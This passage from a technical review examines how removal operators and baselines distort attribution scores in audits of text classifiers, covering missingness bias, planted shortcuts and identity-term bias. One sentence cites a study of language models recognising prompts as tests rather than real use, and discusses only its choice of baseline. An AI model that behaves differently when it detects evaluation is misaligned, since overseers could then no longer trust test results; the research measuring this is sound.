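Hase and colleagues claim that people expect scores to reflect what a model has learned from data, but they present no survey to support this. By "people" they mean a typical person who has heard that the scores identify features "important" to a decision, and they accept that different groups may interpret the scores differently. The claim is plausible for auditors, because an auditor who reports that a model relies on a person's religion is describing something the model has learned to do.

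Their version of the expectation is too strict because they treat any influence of the random seed on a score as unwanted. Two models with the same training data and different seeds can behave differently on ordinary text, and one may rely on a shortcut that the other ignores. An auditor of one of these models wants the scores to show this. The argument still holds, but only when the seed changes the score without changing how the model treats the texts it will actually receive, as with the two classifiers that disagree about "decent".

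A model's outputs on altered inputs may depend on accidents of training, such as the random seed. The single-word classifier example is set up so that the labelled data do not constrain f(MASK). For longer texts, Hase and colleagues infer this dependence from earlier research, which found that seeds and hyperparameters affect neural networks even on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, there is no data to limit these effects. Hase and colleagues did not measure how much attribution scores vary with the seed.

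The inference may exaggerate the problem for lightly altered texts. Neural networks generalize to similar inputs, and a review with one masked word still has all its other words. One could test this directly by training ten classifiers that differ only in their random seeds and comparing how much their outputs vary on intact texts and on masked ones. If the variation were about the same, the seed would be no more of a problem for altered inputs than for ordinary ones.

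Hase and colleagues count masked text as out of distribution even for BERT, which was pretrained to guess masked words, because they compare a fine-tuned model's inputs with its fine-tuning data. Being out of distribution by this definition doesn't show that the model's output is arbitrary, since a sentiment classifier built on BERT can still benefit from the pretraining.

The benefit is probably limited. BERT's pretraining masked only a small share of the tokens in each text, whereas LIME often masks half of them or more. Pretraining also taught the model to predict the missing words, but the model learned to judge sentiment during fine-tuning, when no words were missing. In the single-word classifier, the model has no neighbouring words from which to infer anything about the masked one.

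Some newer models are trained much more on text with missing words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, to restore text after random tokens have been masked. For each training text, the procedure picks a rate between 0 and 1 and masks each token with that probability. The training data therefore ranges from intact texts to fully masked ones, and any set of tokens can be missing. The paper describes removal baselines as "in-distribution by construction" for this model.

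The argument of Hase and colleagues largely does not apply to the task of restoring words, because training shaped the model's outputs on masked inputs. The problem could return if a developer fine-tuned the model as a classifier using only complete texts. It is most serious for ordinary decoders, which are not trained with mask tokens.

An audit's verdict concerns messages that people send, and these contain no mask tokens. The masked output is therefore useful only if it is close to what the model would do with an ordinary message that lacked the word. Experiments have to establish whether it is close, and the answer can differ between models and between removal operators. Hase and colleagues argue against Hooker and colleagues that the response to a mask is simply a fact about the model, and a defender of masking could use the same argument against Hase and colleagues. An auditor could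 label every score "change in output when a mask token replaces this word", and careful readers would not be misled, but the label would not show that the score applies to ordinary messages.

### Five removal operators compared

Hase and colleagues tested how robust classifiers are to different removal operators. They used BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more extensive pretraining, on two tasks. In SST-2, the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In SNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each combination of model and task, they trained ten classifiers with different seeds, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured the drop in accuracy.

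They compared attention masking, the mask token, deletion, the zero vector and marginalising, which is their term for conditional sampling with a language model.

Attention masking and the mask token were the two best operators. The table shows the largest lead, in percentage points of accuracy, that the better of the two had over the third-best operator.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.61 | 5.48 |
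| SST-2 | 2.42 | 4.72 |

The weaker operators were often much further behind. For BERT on SST-2, the zero vector did up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

Familiarity from pretraining can't fully explain why the mask token did better than the zero vector. BERT had processed many mask tokens and no zero vectors in place of words, which is consistent with that explanation. But attention masking did about as well as the mask token, even though BERT's pretraining did not hide words in the middle of a text in this way.

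Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how far the inputs are from the training distribution. They reason that all the operators remove the same number of tokens, so any difference in accuracy must come from what the operator leaves behind. This proxy works well for comparing the mask token with the zero vector, because both put an uninformative marker in the same place. It works less well for deletion, which also removes information about where the missing words were.

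A fall in accuracy is least reliable as a sign of strange inputs when the method is marginalising, because marginalising adds words of its own. If "dull" is missing from "a dull film", BERT may propose "great". The classifier then receives an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning and gives the wrong answer, so accuracy falls even though the input isn't strange.

The experiment also put marginalising at a disadvantage. According to the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took the classifier's majority answer. For marginalising they used only one set, because the method is slow. If a classifier with two classes is right on 70% of the altered versions of a text, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over ten versions is right about 90% of the time,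 with a coin toss settling ties. Errors on versions of the same text are not independent, so the real gain is smaller, but voting could still explain a good part of the 10-point gap. The result is therefore weak evidence against replacing words in context.

Large changes in the scores can also leave accuracy unchanged. If masking a word lowers a classifier's probability for the right class from 0.95 to 0.60, the classifier's answer is still correct, but the word gets an occlusion score of 0.35. So an operator that preserves accuracy may still produce removal artefacts.

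Hase and colleagues provide better evidence that much of the loss occurred because the altered inputs were unlike the training data. When they included altered inputs in training, a remedy discussed later, the differences between the operators they retested almost disappeared.

### Missingness bias

A fall in accuracy doesn't show whether most of the wrong predictions fall in the same class. If masking pushes most texts towards one class, it distorts the scores systematically. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied such shifts in image classifiers and called them missingness bias. They thought the problem was harder for images than for text, because "we can easily remove words from sentences".

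Researchers blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50. With half of each picture blacked out, many of the model's predictions fell into a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were blacked out. A picture covered in black squares looks something like a crossword, so the model was apparently treating the squares as part of the scene.

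Lost information can't explain most of this, because predictions still changed quickly when Jain and colleagues also tried removing the least relevant patches first. Other fillers, such as the dataset's average colour or random colours, gave similar results.

They then tried a vision transformer, which converts each patch of an image into a token, so they could drop the tokens of the missing patches while the others kept their positions, much as attention masking does for text. The predictions stayed evenly spread over the classes. When a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. The model itself accounts for some of the improvement, because the transformer also had far less bias than ResNet-50 when they blacked out patches instead of dropping tokens. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further.

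The bias also affected attribution scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-scoring patches. The top patches for two different colours overlapped barely more than random selections would. An auditor's conclusion about which parts of a picture mattered would therefore have depended mainly on the fill colour.

These experiments support attention masking for text by analogy. They don't show how large the bias is in language models, whose inputs and training differ from those of image classifiers.

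**Measuring the bias.** Jain and colleagues measured how unevenly the predictions spread over the classes. Sridhar and colleagues instead compare the predicted classes before and after removal, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Let p_k be the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class k, and q_k the share of altered inputs that it assigns to that class. In the altered inputs, each feature is missing with a fixed probability. Then

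missingness bias = Σ q_k · ln(q_k / p_k)

where the sum runs over the classes. The result is zero if the shares are the same before and after removal.

Take 1,000 film reviews, of which a classifier calls 500 positive and 500 negative. After an auditor masks half the words, it calls 200 positive and 800 negative. The missingness bias is

0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) = −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193

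A 90–10 split would give 0.368. Sridhar and colleagues report this kind of shift in a brain-scan classifier. When they masked irrelevant parts of a scan, the prediction moved towards "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. In their experience, the bias correlates strongly with the share of features removed.

The formula misses errors that cancel out. If masking changes 250 predictions from positive to negative and 250 from negative to positive, the shares stay at one half and the bias is zero, although half the predictions have changed. An auditor therefore also needs to measure how many predictions change.

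The bias formula can also give a high value to a model that is working correctly. Suppose the auditor masks every word, and all the reviews have the same length. The classifier then receives the same input 1,000 times and gives the same output each time. Even if its probability for "negative" is 0.51, appropriately close to even, the formula counts 1,000 negative predictions and gives a bias of about ln 2, or 0.69. This happens because the formula counts predicted classes and ignores their probabilities. Comparing average probabilities would give this classifier a bias near zero.

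Missingness bias can make a classifier appear to rely on more evidence for one class than for another. Suppose an all-mask text gets a 0.20 probability of being positive, and the auditor uses it as the baseline for Shapley values. By completeness, the scores for a review with a 0.90 probability of being positive add up to 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. For a review with a 0.90 probability of being negative, the auditor explains the negative probability, which is 0.80 for the baseline, so the scores add up to 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The classifier is equally confident about both reviews, but an auditor who flags every word with a score above 0.10 will probably flag several words in the positive review and few or none in the negative one.

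Whether this is an artefact depends on the balance of positive and negative reviews in the training data. If 80% were negative, 0.20 is a reasonable guess for a review with no readable words. Positive reviews then need more evidence to reach the same confidence, and the unequal totals correctly reflect this. If the training data were balanced, the classifier has no such reason to favour "negative", and the difference is a removal artefact.

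### Why the path of integrated gradients leaves the data

Integrated gradients follows a path from the baseline (α = 0) to the real input (α = 1) instead of removing words one by one, but this path also runs through inputs that never appeared in training. With a baseline of zeros, every embedding at α = 0.5 has half its normal length and would match the embedding of a token in the vocabulary only by coincidence.

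A more natural baseline makes the start of the path realistic, but not the points between the baseline and the input. If the auditor compares "Spielberg's new film is long" with "Johnson's new film is long", both sentences are ordinary. But halfway between them, the first word's embedding is the average of those for "Spielberg's" and "Johnson's", which generally doesn't correspond to any word.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this effect on scores in Llama 3.2, a decoder. The model predicts that a person is a "liberal", and the decisive clue in the prompt appears to be the word "Columbia". The paper's method, which uses only the slope at the real input, highlights that word. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives disproportionately high scores to the first few tokens, which obscure "Columbia".

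To find the cause, Liu and colleagues examined the slopes at different points on the path. At α = 0.01, where all the embeddings are close to zero, the slopes were concentrated on the first tokens and fell roughly exponentially with position. They attribute this to attention sinks, decoders' tendency to direct much of their attention to the earliest tokens regardless of content. Further along the path, the largest slopes often belonged to function words such as "and". The slopes matched those of their own method only near the real input.

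The slopes near the baseline were also large, so a short stretch of the path contributed much of the total. Suppose the slope for a token is 40 over the first 5% of the path and 1 over the rest. The first part contributes 0.05 × 40 = 2.00 to the integral and the rest contributes 0.95, so about two thirds of the score comes from inputs that are almost blank. The slopes are probably this steep because Llama models rescale each token's numbers to a standard size before computing attention. When an embedding is close to zero, a tiny change in it becomes a large change after rescaling.

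In an audit, a name at the start of a prompt could get a high score simply because of its position. Checking completeness would not reveal the problem, because the scores can add up to the right total even if they are assigned to the wrong tokens.

The example is only one sentence, and Liu and colleagues judged by reading it that "Columbia" was decisive. They also scored each token by the length of its vector instead of the usual sum, so positive and negative contributions could not cancel. This may have made the early tokens look more important than they would under the standard method.

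A later version of *Jacobian Scopes* includes a larger test on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring tokens in 1,000 passages from each of two datasets and measured how far the log probability of the correct next word fell. The table shows three of the results on LAMBADA, a set of story passages whose last word readers can predict only from the full context. The replacement was a padding token, and higher numbers mean the method found more influential tokens. "Input × gradient" multiplies each embedding by the slope at the real input and uses no path.

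| Model | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.77 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

Using the path made the results much worse for the Llama model but didn't change them for the other two. So the January finding may apply mainly to Llama models, and Liu and colleagues' conclusion that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models in general is too broad. The test may also understate the problem, because it used only 20 steps, starting at α = 0.05, and so skipped the nearly blank inputs around α = 0.01, where Liu and colleagues had found the distortion in their example.

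The test's result depends on how tokens are removed. On a translation task with Gemma 3 4B, integrated gradients beat the best of Liu and colleagues' own methods when zero vectors replaced the tokens, but not when padding tokens did. Liu and colleagues avoided using end-of-sequence tokens as replacements because these can act as attention sinks, but the Qwen models use the same token for padding and end-of-sequence.

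## Verdicts about reliance on shortcuts

Auditors usually can't check a verdict about a model's reasons, because nobody knows which words the model used. Researchers can test such verdicts by planting a shortcut. Suppose a made-up word always comes with the positive label in the training data, and the trained model follows that word regardless of the rest of the text. A good explanation must then give that word the highest score. Bastings and colleagues built a protocol on this idea and used it to compare attribution methods under several baselines and removal operators. Their results show when changing only the baseline determines whether an auditor finds the shortcut.

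### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues used three datasets: SST-2, whose sentences average 20 tokens; IMDB, with film reviews about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They planted three types of shortcut in each, using tokens that occur nowhere else in the data:

- **Single token:** "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present.
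- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the label is 0 if "#0" comes first and 1 if "#1" does.

The two-token types imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" alone doesn't make a review negative. BERT classifiers learn to rely on such ratings and largely ignore the rest of the review.

To create an example, the researchers drew a real text at random, inserted the shortcut tokens at random positions and gave the text the label assigned to that shortcut. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token types, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some original texts and left the label unchanged, so that the model had to learn the combination.

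They then trained one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and tested both on texts that all contain the shortcut. BERT trained on the mixed data was right at least 99.7% of the time for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, which shows that it learned the shortcut. The model trained on the original data was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, which shows that no other words in the test set predict the label.

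Even with these checks, ordinary words may support the same answer as the shortcut, because the planted label agrees with the original one in many of the texts. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

Each method received two scores, precision@k and mean rank. Precision@k is the share of the k highest-scored tokens that were planted, where k is 1 for single-token shortcuts and 2 for the other types. Mean rank is how far down the list an auditor must read, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If the planted tokens "#0" and "#1" rank first and thirtieth, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 30.

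### How much the baseline changes the result

The table averages precision over the nine combinations. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The integrated gradients rows use logits, and the LIME rows use 3,000 random samples per text.

| Method and setting | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero vector | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
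| Integrated gradients, padding token | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| LIME, mask token | 0.78 | – |
| LIME, deletion | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The choice of baseline matters much more for integrated gradients on BERT than on the LSTM, where the zero vector, a poor choice for BERT, is slightly better. The effect also differs greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. Switching from the zero vector to the mask token raised BERT's precision from 0.59 to 0.99 for single tokens in IMDB, but left it at 0.58 for tokens in context in SST-2.

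LIME depends less on the removal operator. Its precision on BERT varied most for tokens in context in SST-2, where it was 0.88 with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token does better than the mask token because it occurs in fine-tuning and the mask token does not. Hase and colleagues did not include the unknown-word token in their comparison of removal operators.

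An auditor who reads the five highest-scored tokens of each review could reach opposite verdicts on the BERT classifier that learned the single-token shortcut in SST-2, depending on the baseline used for integrated gradients. With the mask token as the baseline, the planted token ranks first in 71% of reviews and has a mean rank of 2, so the auditor would report the shortcut. With a zero vector, it ranks first in only 29% of reviews and has a mean rank of 16, worse than the 11 of a random ordering. The auditor would then probably clear the classifier, even though it follows the planted token almost without exception. In the longer IMDB reviews, the same change of baseline moves the mean rank from 1 to 105.

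A mean rank of 16 is possible only if the token is usually near the bottom when it isn't at the top. If it comes first in 29% of reviews, its mean rank in the others is about 22, and these texts average only about 20 tokens without the shortcut. Negative scores rank lowest, so the zero baseline often made the token appear to count against the answer it determined. An auditor who sorted scores by absolute value might have noticed the token.

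This result is hard to defend as the answer to a different but legitimate question. The token decides the label, so a sensible comparison with its absence shouldn't make it evidence for the opposite label. But the zero vector may not be the only cause. With the mask baseline, Bastings and colleagues kept the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text. They mention this precaution only for non-zero baselines, so the zero baseline may have replaced those tokens too. The zero baseline's precision on BERT was also identical, in all nine combinations, to that of input × gradient, which uses no path. This is surprising for a non-linear network and could come from how the program computed the path.

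Some other settings matter more than the choice of baseline. The plain gradient method, which has no baseline, computes the slope of the output with respect to each number in a token's embedding, at the real input, and then combines these slopes into one score. Using the length of the vector of slopes gave an average precision of 0.98 on BERT, while using their mean gave 0.42. This 56-point difference is about twice the 29-point difference between the best and worst baselines for integrated gradients.

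Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the precision of integrated gradients with the mask baseline from 0.65 to 0.43, so this choice matters nearly as much as the baseline. In the plain gradient method, it can't change the ranking of tokens, except through rounding, because switching from the logit to the probability p multiplies every token's gradient by the same number, p(1 − p). This number varies along the path used by integrated gradients, so the ranking can change, as it did in Nguyen's comparison.

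Increasing the number of steps on the path from 100 to 1,000 barely changed the average for the mask baseline, which rose from 0.65 to 0.66. For LIME, the number of random samples mattered more than the operator. With the unknown-word token, using 3,000 samples instead of 100 improved precision on BERT from 0.68 to 0.83.

So an auditor of these BERT models would have gained more from choosing the right method than the right baseline. But the length of the gradient is never negative, so it can't show which label a token pushes the model towards. Each model was trained only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

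Researchers still use the zero vector as a baseline. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses it in integrated gradients, with 50 steps, to find which words lead two Phi-3 decoders to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary decoders never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as an absence of information. For Steerling-8B, they use the mask token instead. The zero vector worked well on the LSTM, so the BERT results don't show that the Phi-3 findings are wrong. Repeating the analysis with a second baseline would show whether the same words still rank highest.

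### Irrelevant text in long prompts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, ran a similar test on decoders with prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. In this needle-in-a-haystack test, they hid a made-up fact, such as the password to "the zone of Hagazin", in a long unrelated passage and asked for it at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they computed each prompt token's attribution score for the answer. The hit ratio is the share of the total score that goes to the system prompt, the hidden message and the question. The ideal is 100%, because everything else in the prompt is irrelevant by design.

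The table gives hit ratios in percent for Mistral-7B, averaged over different positions of the message. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model on random subsets of the tokens. AT2 uses removal experiments to learn how to turn a model's attention weights into scores. Zhang and colleagues propose Attention Bias Optimization (ABO).

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
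|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gradient length | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 45.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

With 10,000 tokens, every existing method gave over 90% of the total score to irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a collapse in accuracy, but the first row falls as well, because the relevant tokens make up a shrinking part of the prompt. Under AT2, the average relevant token had about 3.3 times the score of the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and about 8.2 times at 10,000. The contrast between relevant and irrelevant tokens therefore grew, while the small scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens added up to a larger total. This would mislead an auditor who adds up scores by passage to decide which document an answer came from, but it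 matters less to one who reads only the top of the ranking. Some methods showed little contrast to begin with. On Llama 2 with 4,000 tokens, input × gradient had a lower hit ratio than giving every token the same score.

The poor result for gradient length doesn't contradict its success on BERT, because the hit ratio and precision@k measure different things. The hidden message could have the highest scores in the prompt and still receive a small share of the total. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because no method was tested with more than one. However, removing tokens can't be the only cause of the misplaced scores, because gradient length doesn't remove any.

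**Attention Bias Optimization.** Zhang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords in one prompt and found that the models favoured the first. When they increased the attention paid to the second message, the probability of its password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the answer switched. ABO turns this into an attribution method. It adds an adjustable number α_j, called a bias, to the attention that every token pays to token j, using the same number in all layers. An optimiser then adjusts these numbers over 50 to 200 steps to minimise

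−log p(y | x, α) + λ Σ σ(α_i)

where y is the answer token, x is the prompt and σ squeezes each bias into the range from 0 to 1. The first term favours biases that make the answer more likely. The second, whose weight is λ, penalises large biases, so that only the tokens that help most keep them. The final α_i is the score of token i.

ABO had the highest hit ratio on all three models tested, at every length, but it assigned more than half of the total score to irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens and about 85% at 10,000.

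Since ABO removes no tokens, it avoids gaps, mask tokens and the choice of a baseline text. It still runs the model with attention patterns that training didn't produce, so it doesn't fully remove the out-of-distribution problem. It also measures whether more attention to a word would make the answer more likely, which can differ from whether the model used that word. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 mathematics problems that a model had got wrong by misreading a word, such as "remaining" in "25% of the remaining". Adding a bias that increased attention to the misread words, which they chose by hand, corrected 45 of the answers because the model had not used those words properly.

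In another test of ABO, which does remove tokens, Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scored tokens from long documents and asked questions about what was left. With 95% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of the questions correctly using ABO's selection and 36.2% using AT2's. With half deleted, the accuracies differed by only 0.5 points. The advantage at 95% is useful for shortening prompts, but it partly reflects how well a decoder handles scattered fragments of text.

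### False alarms

In the protocol of Bastings and colleagues, every test text contains a shortcut that the model uses. The results therefore show how often a method misses a shortcut, but not how often it would lead an auditor to report one that doesn't exist. Such false reports are possible because every ranking has a token at the top, even if the model has learned no shortcut.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT to classify random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. The classifiers performed at chance level. Over many sequences, the top-scored token should then occur equally often at each position, but every method favoured some positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the departure from an even spread on BERT was 0.39 to 0.53 for the plain gradient, 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients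 and 0.15 to 0.24 for LIME.

A classifier trained on random labels can still have quirks, and a method that reveals them isn't wrong. But the methods favored different words on the same classifiers, so the classifiers' quirks can't fully explain those preferences. An auditor who repeatedly finds that the first word of a message gets the highest attribution should check whether the same happens with a model trained on shuffled labels.

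Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted a shortcut by adding a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. For one group of models, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark in training. For a second group, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so the watermark carried no information about the label. A third group was trained without watermarks. The first group relied on the watermark. Its score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label.

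All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in every group of models. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in scores between the first two groups. An auditor who took high importance as evidence of reliance would have concluded that all the models relied on the watermark, including the ones that had learned not to use it.

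At least part of this is probably a baseline effect. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale inverted, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures were the same and the models classified them about as well, but integrated gradients now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, for both groups trained with watermarks. They conclude that the scores largely follow the raw pixel values. This may be because integrated gradients multiplies each slope by the distance from the baseline, x_i − b_i. If the baseline is the usual zero, it is a black picture under the normal scale and a white one under the inverted scale. A watermark that brightens the picture is far from black but close to white. In the linear model described earlier, the choice of how to code gender changed a score in the same way.

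### Planted and natural shortcuts

A planted token such as "#0" is easy for an audit to detect because it has no other meaning, it always predicts the label, and the model follows it almost perfectly. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) call such shortcuts "extreme cases" in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. A natural shortcut is more likely to be an ordinary word that the model relies on only partly.

The objection weakens the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. Gradient length reached a precision of 0.98 on "#0", but it might still miss a subtle cue. If integrated gradients with a zero baseline misses even "#0", there is little reason to trust it to find a harder cue. However, the failures may be partly due to how the cues were planted. The made-up tokens got their embeddings during fine-tuning, without BERT's pretraining, and integrated gradients multiplies gradients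 by these embeddings.

Later studies planted more realistic shortcuts. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) uses writing styles, concepts and ordinary words such as "honestly", and lets the researcher adjust how strongly each predicts the label. Eshuijs and colleagues trained the decoder GPT-2 to classify film reviews, planting actors' names in only 0.3% of the training texts. Replacing the actor in a positive review with one whose name had appeared only in negative reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, which suggests that the model relied heavily, but not completely, on the name.

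Eshuijs and colleagues then tested how well attribution scores separate the planted name from random names. LIME and their own method both did better than integrated gradients. Their method needs no altered input because it traces the decisions of individual attention heads back to tokens, and it was better than the other two at finding a natural shortcut, the rating "4/10". These results support the concern about integrated gradients for a decoder and real words, but they don't show how much a different baseline would have helped.

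Researchers don't know in advance whether a model uses a natural shortcut, so they have to establish this by other means. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) did so for MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. The researchers had a language model propose surface patterns, then used statistical tests to select ten that predicted a label, such as a negation in the second sentence. Another model rewrote examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and the researchers measured how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern fell. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 had kept their correct label.

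BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa on only six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern multiplies the odds of its label by ten in the data. So statistics about the training data, like those Ribeiro and colleagues had for "Posting", can't confirm on their own that a model uses a shortcut.

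Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a rewrite can change more than the pattern, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what the pattern contributes. Even so, the patterns they confirmed for BERT and rejected for RoBERTa would make a good test of baselines. An auditor could compute attribution scores for both models with a zero vector, a mask token and an unknown-word token, and see which baseline separates the model that uses a pattern from the one that doesn't. This would work for negation words but less well for word overlap between the two sentences, another pattern they confirmed, because overlap is a relation between words and an attribution method scores each word separately.

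## Verdicts about bias from scores on identity terms

A claim that a toxicity classifier is biased about religion can mean two things. The classifier may give a comment a higher probability of being toxic because it mentions a religion, regardless of which one, or the probability may depend on which religion the comment mentions. An auditor can test for the first by removing the identity term and for the second by replacing it with a term for another religious group.

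The two tests can disagree about the same classifier, as in this invented example:

| "My neighbour is …" | Probability of toxic |
|---|---|
| a term for group A | 0.60 |
| a term for group B | 0.58 |
| a mask token | 0.30 |

Masking the term for group A gives it a score of 0.30, while replacing it with the term for group B changes the output by 0.02. An auditor who counts anything above 0.10 as bias would find the classifier biased using the first method but not the second.

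The scores of 0.30 for group A and 0.28 for group B support the verdict that the classifier treats mentions of either group as a sign of toxicity, provided that the low output for the masked text isn't itself a result of missingness bias. The two scores are too close to support the verdict "biased against group A".

Both kinds of bias do harm. If a website hides every comment above 0.50, this classifier hides harmless remarks about both groups, and people who write about their own religion have the most comments hidden. According to *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), it is well documented that toxicity classifiers learn to treat references to certain identities as signs of toxicity. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) illustrate a difference between groups with a model that rated "Some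 people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%.

### What cancels when the auditor compares two groups

An auditor who scores a term by removing it can miss even a gap as large as the one Garg and colleagues describe. Let m be the model's output when a mask token replaces the last word of "Some people are gay". The occlusion score of "gay" is the output for the full sentence minus m, or 0.98 − m. If m were 0.90, perhaps because insults often follow "some people are" in the training data, the score would be 0.08, and an auditor with a threshold of 0.10 would clear the model.

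The score of "straight" in the same sentence is 0.02 − m, or −0.88. Subtracting one score from the other gives

(0.98 − m) − (0.02 − m) = 0.96

whatever the value of m. The difference between two occlusion scores is therefore the result of the swap, and any removal artefact cancels. This works only if both removals leave the same text, so the two terms need the same number of tokens if each token gets its own mask.

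The artefact doesn't cancel if the auditor compares the average score of "Muslim" in one set of comments with the average score of "Christian" in another, because the surrounding words differ and so m does too. With integrated gradients, the totals for the two sentences about gay and straight people differ by 0.96, by completeness, if the baseline is the same, but the method may assign part of that difference to the shared words "some", "people" and "are".

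To test whether mentioning a group at all changes the model's output, an auditor can replace the identity term with ordinary words that mark no group, such as "tall" or "retired", instead of a mask token. The result depends on the words chosen, so the auditor needs to try several. The auditor also needs control rewordings to measure how much any edit changes the output.

Some bias doesn't show up in an identity term's score. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* conjectures that classifiers also associate indirect references to a group with toxicity. If a comment mentions a Muslim neighbour and a mosque, masking "Muslim" leaves "mosque" in place, and the score for "Muslim" can be low because the two words are redundant.

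Naming a group can also change how a classifier treats the rest of the sentence. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) tested a toxicity classifier with short templates. The classifier was sensitive to negative sentiment for some classes of toxicity when the subject was "they", but with an identity term as the subject, it became sensitive to neutral sentiment for some classes, and in some cases to positive sentiment. An auditor who tests an identity term only in neutral sentences could miss this.

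### Comparing scores with swaps

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured how well attribution scores identify predictions that change when the group mentioned in a comment changes. They used two datasets of online comments labelled for toxicity, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. The groups were black and white people, women and men, and Christians, Muslims and Jews. They left out comments that used slurs for a group, since a slur is a fair reason to call a comment toxic.

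They fine-tuned two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers, and asked decoders from the Llama and Qwen families whether each comment was toxic. They then ran 16 variants of attribution methods, many of which differ only in whether they use the mean or the length of the vector computed for each token.

For each comment x, they computed two quantities. The reliance score is the attribution score of the identity token, or, if there are several, the one with the largest absolute value. The individual unfairness is

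IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|

where f is the probability of the class that the model predicted for x, and the average runs over versions x′ in which words for each of the other groups replace the identity words. With two groups, this is the size of the change after a swap, so the classifier in the opening example has an unfairness of 0.02.

With three groups, the formula can miss a difference because it averages before taking the absolute value. Suppose the model assigns a toxicity probability of 0.60 to a comment about Muslims, 0.40 to the version about Christians, and 0.80 to the version about Jews. The other two average 0.60, so the formula gives an unfairness of zero for the comment about Muslims.

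Wang and colleagues then calculated the correlation between reliance and unfairness separately for each combination of group and predicted class, and averaged the absolute values. The table shows results for race in Civil Comments, with comprehensiveness in percentage points. "Attention" uses the model's attention weights as scores, and DecompX traces each token's contribution through the layers of an encoder. KernelSHAP fits a linear formula, as LIME does, and uses it to estimate Shapley values.

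| Method | Correlation, BERT | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
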